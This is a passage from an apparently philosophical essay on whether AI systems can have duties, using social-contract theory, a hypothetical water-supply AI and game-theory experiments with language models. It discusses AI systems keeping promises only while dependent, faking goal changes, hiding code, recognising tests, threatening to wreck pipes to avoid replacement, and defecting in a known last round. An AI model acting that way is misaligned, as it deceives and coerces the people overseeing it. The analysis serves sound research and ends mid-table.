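Railton answers that successful agents don't reason like that. He contrasts the rational self-interested agent, which cares only about its own payoff, with what he calls a reasonable agent, which gives some weight to other agents' goals and will start cooperating without a guarantee of return. Its first move is a credible signal because cooperating without protection risks a loss, which makes the move hard to dismiss as a trick. Under Hobbes's law of gratitude, whoever receives such a favour should not make the giver regret it. If the receiver cooperates in return, the two can together produce 6 units of value a round instead of 2.

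Suppose two self-driving cars, each trying to go first, reach a Y-junction where neither has priority. If neither gives way, both stay stuck, and if both go, they collide. If one signals that it will wait, the other can clear the junction and the first loses only a few seconds. Merging onto a busy road is harder. A driver who sees a gap has to work out whether the car behind it is letting them in or is about to speed up. Railton argues that a car can't do this well unless it treats other drivers as agents with their own intentions. Chess programs never needed to treat their opponents this way.

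Cooperation on the road also has to be conditional. When someone races past the queue at a construction site and tries to squeeze in at the front, the other drivers close the gaps. Railton says that early versions of Waymo's self-driving car were too polite. Drivers in California learned that the car would stop if they cut in front of it, so it had to become more assertive.

Two cars that meet at a junction will probably never meet again, so it is hard to see how either could be punished later. Railton gives two answers, general reciprocity and reputation. Under general reciprocity, a car that gives way today benefits tomorrow when some other car gives way to it. He points to junctions in Vietnam where cars, motorbikes and pedestrians cross in a continuous flow without traffic lights or lanes. As for reputation, ride-hailing apps let drivers and passengers rate each other, and self-driving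 cars could share such records far more widely. Cars that had never met a particular car could then check its record, which would make a series of single encounters more like one long game. The table gives some idea of how good the records would have to be. If only half of all bad merges were discovered, the cars would need a *d* of about 0.67 instead of 0.5.

Railton overstates the contrast between the two sorts of agent when he says that rational, self-interested agents won't cooperate in the first round. That is true if they play only once or for a known number of rounds, but not if the game has no known end. Suppose an agent that cares only about itself is stuck in mutual defection, and its *d* is 0.9. It could cooperate for two rounds to see whether the other side responded in the second. With the payoffs above, this is worth trying if the chance of a lasting response is slightly better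 than one in ten. So self-interest alone can explain a good deal of cooperation. Railton's extra disposition matters for last rounds, for strangers without records, and for cheating that nobody would notice, which are also the cases where it would matter most whether a system had duties.

Most people seem to have this disposition. Railton cites experiments in which researchers visited small-scale societies and asked people to divide real money, sometimes worth about a day's wages, with someone whose identity they didn't know. A purely self-interested person would have kept everything, but people didn't generally do that in any of the societies. In a version where the other person could refuse the offer and leave both with nothing, people often turned down low offers.

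This argument gives the town's system duties to the town only because the town was its partner. Norms that grow out of cooperation protect those who take part in it. Railton also imagines Tesla cars that tell each other about free parking spaces and send decoys to mislead other drivers. The Teslas cooperate very well with each other but leave other drivers worse off. AI systems could likewise be completely honest with each other and still cheat people.

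### From cars to AI agents in general

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) applies the argument to AI agents of every kind. It argues that these agents will need to regulate one another by ethical and legal norms for essentially the same reasons as humans do. Whatever its goals, an agent needs some freedom, security and resources to pursue them, and it is worse off among others who coerce and deceive it. The proposed norms restrict harm, coercion, deception and the breaking of agreements, and favour cooperation and reciprocity.

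Chai and Railton point out that we already hold corporations to norms like these. They think it is enough that a corporation can pursue goals, cooperate, follow or violate norms, and do better or worse as a result. That would make step 5 fairly easy to satisfy, since an AI agent could be subject to the norms of cooperation without anything like a conscience.

Chai and Railton are less confident that AI agents would follow such norms. Natural selection favoured sociability in humans over many generations. AI systems learn from data that humans produced, but nothing comparable has shaped their basic dispositions. Chai and Railton write that the full answer to why an AI agent should care about the norms depends on its reward function, meaning whatever its training leads it to pursue. Somebody therefore has to make the system reasonable. According to the University of Delaware's *Living with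 Artificial Agents* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Railton that March, concern for safety and ethics needs to be part of what guides an AI agent from within. In the Uehiro Lectures he suggested building in several overlapping motives, such as a readiness to help strangers, a dislike of unfairness and a concern for reputation, because engineers make things safe by including backups. Regulators could then certify the result.

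### Interests without consciousness

Railton defines an agent's interests by its goals, so that something is in its interest if it leaves the agent better placed to achieve them. On this definition, AI systems could have interests even if they feel nothing. Railton gives the example of a college whose students want it to sell its oil shares. The head of the college and everyone on the board privately agree with the students. But the head replies that a sale would reduce the college's income and put off donors, and that the board's job is to look after the college's interests. Donors could even take the head to court for neglecting those interests, which aren't the interests of anyone on the board, and the judges would then have to decide what they were.

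Railton gave Devolder another example, in which a human owes something to a machine. An AI system that trades on financial markets has built up some money of its own and lends part of it to a person, who promises to repay it and then doesn't. Railton thinks the borrower has treated the system unfairly, because the system dealt honestly and made the loan on the understanding that it would be repaid. The borrower has inner experiences and the lender may have none, but Railton can't see how that affects whether the deal was fair.

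He treats concern for others in the same way. Being concerned about someone here means giving their goals some weight in one's own decisions, which doesn't require warm feelings. Automated fishing boats that each value only their own catch will overfish, but they can learn to fish sustainably if each also gives some weight to how the others do. The last row of the table shows the same effect in the town's dilemma, where even a small weight on the other side's payoff lowers the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.37.

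Kiener reports that the philosopher Jeff McMahan and others in the audience objected to this use of "interests". They said that, in the sense that matters to philosophers, satisfying an interest increases someone's well-being, and that AI systems have no well-being. Railton conceded that artificial interests differ from human ones but insisted they are real, because events can advance or set back a system's objectives. Kiener has the same doubt about "benefit", which may be only a metaphor when we apply it to something that can't feel.

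McMahan could object to the college example. A college's interests seem to matter because its students and teachers matter, and if there were no people behind it, it isn't clear why anyone should care whether it achieved its goals. This is a serious problem for the loan example, where the question is what a person owes a machine, but much less so for the town example, because nobody doubts that the townspeople have well-being. For the system to owe them a duty under this argument, it needs goals that cooperation can advance, so that it has a reason to join in and something to lose if the others shut it out. Its gains don't also have to be good for it in McMahan's sense.

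Gratitude may be an exception. Perhaps the system can owe the town something in return for fifteen years of maintenance only if the maintenance was good for the system. A promise can create a duty without benefiting the one who makes it. A college that takes a donor's money and agrees to name a library after her owes her the name, whether or not colleges can have well-being.

### Trust and accountability

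Kiener also questions treating AI systems as parties to a social contract. A friend who promises to help someone move house but doesn't turn up betrays their trust, whereas a computer that breaks down betrays nobody, even if its owner was relying on it. We normally place the kind of trust that can be betrayed only in full moral agents, and Railton says repeatedly that AI systems aren't moral agents. If so, people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them, and Railton is using a thinner notion of trust than social contract theorists do.

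This would be circular as an argument that AI systems can't have duties. A system can betray the town only if it owes the town something, and whether it can owe anything is in dispute. But Kiener has found a gap between Railton's lectures and step 5. Railton argues that AI systems could be "allies", which notice harm and unfairness and respond to them well, without being moral agents. Such an ally might follow every norm of cooperation and still owe nobody anything. The argument for duties needs the further premise that the system can do wrong, though on Semler's account it needn't be fully responsible.

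Kiener's other doubt is about accountability, since the parties to a contract must be able to hold each other to account. He reports that Railton agrees AI systems aren't yet accountable in any morally relevant sense. Chai and Railton have since suggested that people could make an AI agent accountable by limiting its resources or freedom of action as a penalty, and that the agent would learn from the setback because it has goals. They admit that it may be hard to tell which agent to penalize, since a self-driving car's program runs partly in the cloud.

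Penalties like these would give AI systems a reason to behave, as Hobbes wanted, but wouldn't make them answerable in Darwall's sense. A dog can learn from being penalized without seeing that a complaint against it is justified.

### Who has to go first?

Railton reads Hobbes as telling people to start cooperating even with no security that others will respond, but in chapter 14 Hobbes seems to advise the opposite. He writes that when no power exists to enforce an agreement, whoever carries out his side first "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". He also says that if other people won't give up their rights, nobody has a reason to give up his own, because he would only make himself their prey.

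Railton replies that people can't set up a government, or get anyone to obey it, unless they already cooperate to some extent, so cooperation must have come before enforcement. This is a fair point about Hobbes's theory as a whole, but it doesn't explain away what he wrote about going first.

Hobbes's distinction between covenants and gifts helps Railton's argument. According to chapter 14, someone who hands something over in the hope of winning friendship or service has made a gift, and the law of gratitude then applies to whoever accepts it. An opening act of cooperation could be a gift of this kind, and making it is sensible if the giver can bear the loss. A car that gives way at a junction risks losing a few seconds, while a man who lays down his weapons in a civil war may be risking his life, and Hobbes was worried about the second sort of case. But in Hobbes's terms, someone who accepts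 a gift and gives nothing back is ungrateful, not unjust, so opening moves understood as gifts would create a weaker duty than promises do.

None of this helps the town's system much, because the town has already performed its side by relying on the promise. That is one of the two situations in which Hobbes tells the Foole to keep his covenant. The generators don't release the system from its promise either. Hobbes allows fear of being cheated to cancel a covenant only if something new has happened to justify the fear, and the generators are no reason to suspect the town of anything.

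Hobbes also says in chapter 15 that nothing is unjust until there is a power strong enough to make people lose more by breaking a covenant than they gain. By that standard, cutting off the water would not be unjust if no court or government could compel the system to do anything. This is hard to reconcile with his reply to the Foole, which covers people who have already received what they bargained for, whether or not anyone can force them to do their part. A reader who wants to use Hobbes to show that a very powerful system has duties will have to rely on the reply and give less weight to the other passage.

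### Advantage and obligation

In 1912, the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard raised a more basic objection to a whole family of moral theories. If a man asks why he ought to keep his promise, and we show him that keeping it will be good for him, we may make him want to keep it, but we haven't shown that he ought to. The same objection applies to the town. A system that keeps the water on because 3 every year is worth more than 5 once has a good self-interested reason to do so, but that calculation can't show that it owes this to the town.

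Hobbes is open to this complaint, since he equates reason with benefit and says that promises get their strength from fear of the consequences of breaking them. Yet he thought there was more to justice than calculation. In chapter 15 he says that an unjust man doesn't become just by behaving well out of fear, because apparent benefit still governs his will. Conduct is truly just when it comes from a rare nobility of character that makes a man scorn to owe his comforts to fraud or broken promises. By that standard, the calculating system wouldn't be just even though it keeps its promises.

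The best reply to Prichard separates the reason for having a rule from the reason for following it on a given occasion. Shops have queues because queues save everyone trouble. But the woman at the front is entitled to be served next because it is her turn, even if serving someone else would save more trouble. In the same way, promising may exist because it lets agents with different goals depend on each other. Once the system has made a promise, its reason to supply the water is that it promised, and it doesn't have to work out each year whether supplying it still serves its goals.

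Railton seems to have something like this in mind. He told Devolder that he has an obligation to be honest with self-driving cars, because the reasons we usually give for moral obligations apply to them too. Honesty promotes mutual understanding and lets those with conflicting goals each get more of what they want. He was talking about what humans owe machines, but the same reasons would apply to what a machine owes humans, if it can have duties at all. He also objects to the unpaid loan because it was unfair to the lender, not because it was imprudent, since the borrower may be much better off for keeping the money.

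The five steps explain why agents would want norms against harm, deceit and broken promises. To show that a particular system is bound by those norms even when it would gain by breaking them, we also need a claim about fairness, that it is wrong to take the benefits of other people's cooperation and then refuse to do one's share. Most people accept that claim, and it fits the town very well, since the system received years of maintenance and electricity from people who kept their side of the bargain. But it is a moral claim, and nobody can derive it from what each party stands to gain. A follower of Hobbes who wants to do without it has to show that keeping the promise is rational even when the system would gain by breaking it, which is what Gauthier tried to do.

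## Whether keeping agreements is rational for an AI system

In 1967, Gauthier wrote that advantage alone could never justify accepting a real disadvantage. If that is right, the town's water system has no self-interested reason to keep its promise once it would gain more by breaking it. Gauthier admits in *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983) that he was wrong, and his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) works out the new view in detail.

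Gauthier argues that how an agent chooses affects which choices it gets to make. People who can tell that an agent will cheat won't cooperate with it, so an agent that keeps agreements gets better opportunities than an egoist does. Gauthier accepts that, in any single prisoner's dilemma, an egoist can blame the other player for the bad result, because he couldn't have done any better given what that player did. But the egoist is making the most of poor opportunities, which are poor partly because of how he chooses.

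*Morals by Agreement* compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer does whatever it expects will benefit it most on each occasion. A constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements with others who are disposed to keep them, even when cheating would benefit it more. It treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would.

First suppose that everyone can see what everyone else is disposed to do. With the town's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a straightforward maximizer gets 1 from every encounter, because nobody cooperates with it. A constrained maximizer gets 3 with its own kind and 1 with anyone else, so it can expect 2 if half the others are constrained maximizers. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) sets out the general calculation, which shows that constraint never does worse and does better whenever there is any chance of meeting another constrained maximizer.

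Gauthier imagines a woman who knows that she will face such a choice only once. If she and the others can read each other's dispositions, she still does better as a constrained maximizer. His argument therefore covers last rounds and strangers, where the argument from repeated play failed. She chooses her new disposition for selfish reasons, but this choice is her "last act as an egoist", because afterwards she keeps fair agreements without checking whether each one benefits her.

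### How well agents must read each other

Derek Parfit pointed out that the early version of Gauthier's argument assumed that agents' dispositions are fully visible, which is never the case. Gauthier then assumed only that agents are translucent, meaning that they can guess each other's dispositions better than chance but sometimes make mistakes. Constrained maximizers therefore sometimes miss a chance to cooperate and sometimes trust a cheat.

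To find out how many mistakes constrained maximizers can make and still benefit from their constraint, Gauthier scales the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Cooperation is worth *u″* to each side and mutual defection is worth *u′*. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate when they meet, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one when they meet.

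A constrained maximizer starts from *u′*, which it gets whenever neither side cooperates. With probability *rp* it meets one of its own kind, they recognize each other, and it gains a further *u″* − *u′*. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* it trusts a cheat and loses *u′*. Its expected payoff is therefore:

*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*

A straightforward maximizer also starts from *u′*. With probability *rq* it fools a constrained maximizer and gains a further 1 − *u′*, so it can expect:

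*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

Constraint pays better when:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*))

The first fraction compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second compares the loss from trusting a cheat with the gain from cooperating, and that loss counts more when there are more cheats.

If cooperation is worth 2/3, mutual defection is worth 1/3 and half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3. To do better than straightforward maximizers, constrained maximizers must then be more than three times as likely to recognize each other as to be exploited by a straightforward one. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, a constrained maximizer can expect 0.45 and a straightforward one 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.4, those figures become about 0.42 and 0.47.

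The table gives the ratio that *p*/*q* must exceed for other sets of payoffs. Each row lists the agent's payoffs for exploiting, cooperating, mutual defection and being exploited.

| Payoffs to the agent | 9 in 10 constrained | Half constrained | 1 in 10 constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2.1 | 3 | 11 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 (the town's system in its early years) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | 3.2 | 5 | 21 |
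| 5, 3, 2.5, 0 | 5.6 | 10 | 50 |
| 5, 3, 3, 0 (the system with its own generators) | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

As an AI system gets better at managing alone, it gains less from cooperation, so fewer mistakes in judging others are enough to make keeping agreements not worthwhile. Once it does just as well alone, keeping agreements can't benefit it, however accurately it judges others.

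A simpler calculation suits the town and its system better, because they aren't a large population of similar agents. Assume the system understands people well enough never to be exploited, and only the town has to judge whom to trust. If the town trusts a genuine promise-keeper with probability *a* and a fake one with probability *b*, then in the early years a genuine keeper can expect 1 + 2*a* and a fake 1 + 4*b*. A genuine keeper does better if *a* is more than twice *b*. This isn't a demanding standard, since a town that trusted 90% of genuine keepers could be fooled by as many as 44% of fakes and honesty would still be the better policy for the system. But if people can't tell the difference at all, a fake always does better.

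The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to making morality depend on how well agents can detect and hide dishonesty. On Gauthier's view, people who are bad at spotting liars have less protection than people who are good at it, and an agent could escape its duties by getting better at hiding its intentions. Gauthier concedes that pretending to be trustworthy can sometimes be the rational policy, but replies that others may be too good at detecting the pretense, or that the psychological strain of keeping it up may be too great. The point about strain is plausible for people, but there is little reason to expect a language model to find pretending tiring.

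### The other agents

The formula treats the share of constrained maximizers as fixed. Mintoff thinks this is inconsistent, because Gauthier requires agents to consider how others will respond to them when they decide whether to cooperate, but not when they choose their dispositions. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, similarly objects that the argument fits only a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers.

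Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, with Gauthier's payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3. Constrained agents then do better than cheats if they make up more than a third of the population. If agents copy whichever strategy is doing better, everyone will end up constrained when the constrained share starts above a third, and everyone will end up cheating when it starts below. So the argument can explain why a cooperative society stays cooperative, but not how a society of cheats could become cooperative.

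AI systems may differ from people here. A company that trains one model and runs millions of copies decides the disposition of all of them at once, and a few such companies could move the population past the threshold. The choice of disposition would then belong mostly to developers, and the argument would give them a reason to build constrained maximizers, whether or not it gave the systems a reason to become them.

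Mintoff also describes a standoff in which two constrained maximizers each cooperate only if they expect the other to. Their dispositions don't lead either of them to start cooperating, even if each can see the other's disposition perfectly. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers would be circular. Richmond Campbell suggested looking instead for agents who would cooperate if the other player had already done so. That is enough for the town, which has already cooperated by keeping the system and scrapping the valves.

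A harder problem arises when agents can't choose their partners one at a time. In an example from Gauthier's lecture, ten people can each pay $5 for a unit of some shared good that is worth $1 to everyone. If all ten pay, each ends up $5 better off. Now suppose that four of them cheat, and everybody knows who they are. The other six still gain $1 each if they all pay, but the cheats gain $6 each, and the six can't keep them from enjoying the good. Gauthier's argument therefore depends on being able to shut cheats out as well as spot them. The council could have shut the system out in year six by replacing it, but people would find it much harder to shut a badly behaved AI system out of a shared power grid or a stable climate.

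### Programs that read each other

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson wrote Gauthier's agents as computer programs that could inspect each other before playing. He argued that a program could do better than a constrained maximizer by cooperating only when this was necessary to get the other player's cooperation. Such a program cooperates with players that require cooperation in return but cheats those that cooperate regardless, so it would exploit people who trusted every machine.

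Moshe Tennenholtz's article "Program Equilibrium" (2004) shows that two players can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, without any reputation or court, when each submits a program to play for them and the programs can read each other's text. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Cooperation is possible here because *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.

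This program is brittle, since one extra space in the text would make it defect. A more flexible program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs can avoid Mintoff's standoff, with each waiting for a proof about the other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. The theorem says, roughly, that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. This reasoning can itself be carried out in the formal system, so by Löb's theorem the system can prove that both programs cooperate. If the programs can search for long enough, they will find a proof and cooperate.

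People can't submit programs to play for them in this way, and they would struggle to read the AI system's program. A trained neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and someone could publish them all without anyone being able to tell whether the network will keep a promise in nine years' time. People could monitor its actions and written reasoning, but that is getting less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its tests of models before their release, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

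Other AI systems may be better than people at discerning an AI system's goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that a community of AI systems could let a trusted program examine their code and reveal only their goals. If AI systems can discern each other's goals and people can't, then by Gauthier's argument, AI systems have a much better reason to keep their promises to each other than to people.

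### From the disposition to the act

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sums up the argument in two steps. It is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who have the same disposition, and once an agent has it, it is rational to act on it. The town needs both steps because, by the fifteenth year, the system already has everything that the council's trust could bring it. Even if it was rational for the system to become trustworthy, it might still lack a reason to go on supplying water.

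Carlsmith uses an example to show that the second step can fail. An eccentric offers ten million dollars to anyone who presses a button that will dispose them, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of their hair if someone shouts "Eureka!" Pressing the button is well worth it. But if a roommate then shouts the word, tearing out hair hardly seems rational.

As Carlsmith himself notes, a follower of Gauthier can answer that the eccentric paid for pressing the button, whatever happened later. Parfit's hitchhiker case is closer to the town's. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading people will rescue him only if she expects him to pay her once they are out of the desert. If he would decide on arrival that paying was pointless, she leaves him there, so he gets the ride because he would pay. Carlsmith is happy to pay in cases like this, though he doesn't much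 mind whether we call paying rational.

He thinks that people who do want to call it rational would be better off with newer theories, such as the functional decision theory defended by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Very roughly, an agent following it should choose as if it were deciding the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in someone else's accurate prediction of it. The hitchhiker should pay because the driver's prediction depended on how he would reason. If she picked him up only because she liked his shirt, the theory gives him no such reason. The town's system has the hitchhiker's reason to keep its promise if the council trusted it in the sixth year because engineers had studied how it reasoned about promises, but not if the councillors were simply impressed by a well-written letter.

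The inference from a rational disposition to a rational act also supports some unpleasant acts. Suppose the system had threatened to wreck the pipes if the council tried to replace it, and the threat was worth making because the system would probably never have to carry it out. If the council tried anyway, the same reasoning would make it rational to wreck the pipes, even if that left both sides worse off. Gauthier was aware of this, since he applied his argument to nuclear deterrence. He could say that morality includes only dispositions that benefit everyone, but wrecking the pipes would still be rational by his argument.

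Carlsmith's more serious objection is to hypothetical agreements. Gauthier's morality consists largely of terms that rational people would have agreed to in a bargain they never held. But people would have agreed to almost anything if offered enough, and nobody thinks they must now act on those imaginary deals. In 2013 Gauthier argued that his imaginary bargain binds people because following its terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Carlsmith replies that an egoist needn't care about that.

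The system actually made the town a promise, so this objection matters much more for people with whom it has never made any agreement.

### A promise made while weak

If the system chose its disposition afresh in the fifteenth year, it would have no reason to choose constraint towards the town, as the last row of the table shows. Gauthier could reply that we should look at the sixth year, when the system needed the council's trust. Suppose the promise brought it 3 a year instead of 1 for the nine years until it could manage alone, a total gain of 18. Suppose also that supplying the town after that leaves it 0.2 a year worse off than using the water elsewhere. It could then supply the town for another ninety years before its losses equalled that gain. So in the sixth year it was well worth becoming a system that would keep its word even when it was strong, if the council wouldn't have trusted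 any other kind.

That condition is hard to meet. Mintoff points out that Gauthier's argument compares only two dispositions, and the system has a more profitable option. It could keep its promises only while it needs the other party. Such a system collects the same 18 and then saves 0.2 a year. It does worse only if the council can tell in the sixth year that it wouldn't keep its word permanently.

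The town's records can't show which of the two kinds a system is, because the two kinds differ only in what they would do once they no longer needed people, and neither has been in that position. Engineers could stage a test in which the system seemed to be independent already, but a capable system might recognize the test. Otherwise they would have to examine the system's internal workings to predict how it would treat people it no longer needed. Gauthier's argument can cover promises that an AI system makes while weak, but only if people can tell how it is disposed to act far better than everyday cooperation requires.

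The system might also object that it never agreed freely, since the council was thinking of replacing it. Gauthier's constrained maximizers keep only agreements whose terms are nearly fair, and they don't count a bargain as fair if one side got its way by force. Very roughly, his test is whether one party made the other worse off than it would have been if the first party had been absent. Without the town, the system would have had no power or maintenance, so the complaint fails because the council was threatening to stop helping it, not to harm it.

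An AI system's complaint about the terms of an agreement could be more successful. Gauthier measures each side's concession as the share of its possible gain that it gives up, and he favours the agreement that keeps the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose two agents have $100 to divide and get nothing unless they agree. With an even split, each gives up 50% of what it could have claimed. With a split of $80 and $20, one gives up 20% and the other 80%, so Gauthier favours the even split. If a weak AI system had promised to work forever for almost nothing, a constrained maximizer in its position could abandon the agreement once it became strong. People who want their agreements with AI systems to last therefore have a reason to offer decent terms while they are still the stronger party.

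### Systems that rewrite their own goals

An AI system might be able to make itself want to keep a promise, which people usually can't do. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which Alice can be nice or mean to an AI system, and the system promises to reward her if she is nice. Once she has been nice, rewarding her only makes the system worse off. Alice expects this, so she is mean, and both lose. But if the system first changes its goals so that it strongly dislikes breaking its word, and Alice can see the change, she can believe the promise.

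An agent could serve its current goals by giving them up if others respond to the goals themselves and not just to its behavior. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a villain who has a brain scanner and will destroy everything the agent values unless it changes its goals. Behaving differently while keeping the old goals won't satisfy him, because he can see them. In less dramatic cases, a system has reason to change its goals if others will treat it better as a result, if it cares how they treat it, and if they can see at least part of the change.

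In the sixth year, the town's system could have given itself a penalty of 3 for breaking its promise. Breaking it would then be worth 2 instead of 5, and keeping it would still be worth 3. This avoids the problem of whether acting on a rational disposition is itself rational. Gauthier's constrained maximizer sees that it would gain by cheating and refrains, whereas the modified system supplies the water because doing so best serves its new goals.

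Miller and colleagues compare an AI system's ability to change its own goals to a spell that forces people to tell the truth. If everyone could cast it on themselves before a first date or a trial, anyone who didn't would look dishonest. The ability to change goals would also make a reputation worth less, because a system caught cheating could rewrite itself and ask for a fresh start. The same ability could make a system a worse partner. If it rewrote itself to hate any deal that gave it less than $80 out of $100, the other side might well give in.

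A rational system might commit itself to keeping certain promises but remain free to deceive people about other things. In another of their examples, an AI system defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and only raids the fields if it can't tell which it is facing. A system that couldn't lie would announce that its castle was strong whenever it was, so its silence would reveal a weak castle, and it would lose the castle half the time. If everyone knew the system could lie, the attacker couldn't rely on its announcements and would only raid the fields.

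There is good reason to think the commitment might last. A system normally judges any further change to its goals by the goals it has now. Once it really cared about keeping its promise to the town, it would try to prevent a return to its old goals, because that would lead it to fail the town. This would remain true if it became stronger. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AI system that cares only about making paperclips adds human welfare to its goals so that its programmers won't switch it off. It later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to.

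But the system would have done even better by its original goals if it had only pretended to change them. It could also have changed them sincerely but hidden code that would later restore the old ones. The changed system would then be a victim of its earlier self, and Miller and colleagues expect it to spend resources searching for such code. People who know this is possible will trust the change less, which makes changing goals less worthwhile.

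Later bargains could undo the commitment too. Suppose a system devoted to making paperclips and another devoted to making thumbtacks each adopt both goals so that they can trust each other. A more powerful system, which aims to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. If they expect giving in to produce enough extra thumbtacks, they will agree, and the original paperclip system will end up working to eliminate paperclips. It could have prevented this by adding a rule against any further change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goals. But if the town's system had such a rule, its original goals would still influence its later choices, and the council would have less reason to trust it.

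A system that expects to become the most powerful agent very quickly has little reason to change its goals for anyone, so it has to make the commitment while it still needs people. Those people also have to be able to check it. A system with a short, readable list of goals could edit the list in front of the council, but a trained network has no such list, and the council couldn't verify a message announcing that it had changed its goals. Engineers might also retrain the network afterwards, as the town's engineers did twice, and accidentally undo the change.

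### Why breaking the promise would be a mistake

Even if this argument worked and it would be irrational for the system to cut off the water, Carlsmith thinks Gauthier gives the wrong explanation of what is bad about such an act. Carlsmith imagines an egoist who beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's view, the egoist's mistake is ultimately that people with his disposition do worse for themselves. The victim's injuries matter only because they explain why others wouldn't want to deal with such a person. Similarly, a family without water would matter only because of what the system stood to lose by being willing to abandon them.

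This is close to Prichard's objection, and Gauthier can give the same reply, that the reason for having a rule needn't be the reason for following it. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier says that a truly just person is moved by the justice of an act and doesn't merely put up with the rules. This makes the agent's thinking more like ordinary moral thinking, but it doesn't fully answer Carlsmith, who also wants to know why the act is wrong.

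Carlsmith used to think the objection was decisive but now finds it less convincing. If reasons depend on what an agent cares about, the obvious alternative to Gauthier's theory gives an agent that doesn't care about homeless men no reason to leave them alone. Gauthier at least tries to provide one. He also expects people who gain from working together to start caring about each other for their own sake, as members of an orchestra might. People do often become fond of those they work with, but an AI system would do so only if its training had made it that way.

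## What experiments show about AI systems' cooperation and promise-keeping

The cooperative argument requires AI systems that return cooperation, and Gauthier's version requires ones that keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. Researchers have tested for both by having language models play games for points. A good result can show that a model meets one of the argument's conditions, such as reliability, at least in the games it played. It can't show that the model has duties to anyone, and a bad result wouldn't rule them out, since the swindler still owes his debts despite his record.

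### A known last round

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 ten-round games against each other, 63 of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. They also set the models against simple programs, including one that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with this program after that first defection. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in the third round.

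Researchers also told GPT-4 in advance that its partner, a computer program, would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round. This is weak evidence about newer systems, because GPT-4 is now an old model and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. But few experiments have tested how a model treats a partner that it knows won't retaliate.

In a game with a known end, nobody can retaliate after the last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with about 52,000 trials. The standard prisoner's dilemma used the town's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt specified ten rounds. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games combined.

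| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% | 2% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine but never in round ten, the last round, whereas people usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in a known last round. Gemini behaved as a system would if it kept its promises only while it needed the other party, and someone who had watched only the first nine rounds would have thought it was a fairly good partner.

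Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may simply not reason about the last round. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the model mostly copied its partner's previous move. If it did this in round ten at the same rates as in other rounds, and about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine, it would have cooperated 57% of the time (0.59 × 0.93 + 0.41 × 0.045 ≈ 0.57). The fall from nearly 100% would then be a response to partners' defections rather than to the end of the game.

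The exact percentages deserve some caution because the most capable models played each combination only once, and only against fixed programs. The reported trial counts also conflict, with 54,560 for one part of the study but 51,906 for the whole. Still, a drop to zero in the one round where defection is safe is hard to explain as noise, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same drop.

It also matters whether the players knew which round was the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) explains in a correction that the models were never told how long its fifteen-round games would last. They cooperated about 90% of the time right to the end, but this doesn't show what they would do in a round they knew was the last.

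Affonso's most worrying result for the town may be how much cooperation changed between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. The town's engineers retrained their system twice after it made its promise, so nobody could assume the system was still as willing to keep it.

### Repetition, records and contracts

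In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas. They then changed the conditions to see what would make the models cooperate. They ran every match-up three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

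| Conditions | Average score |
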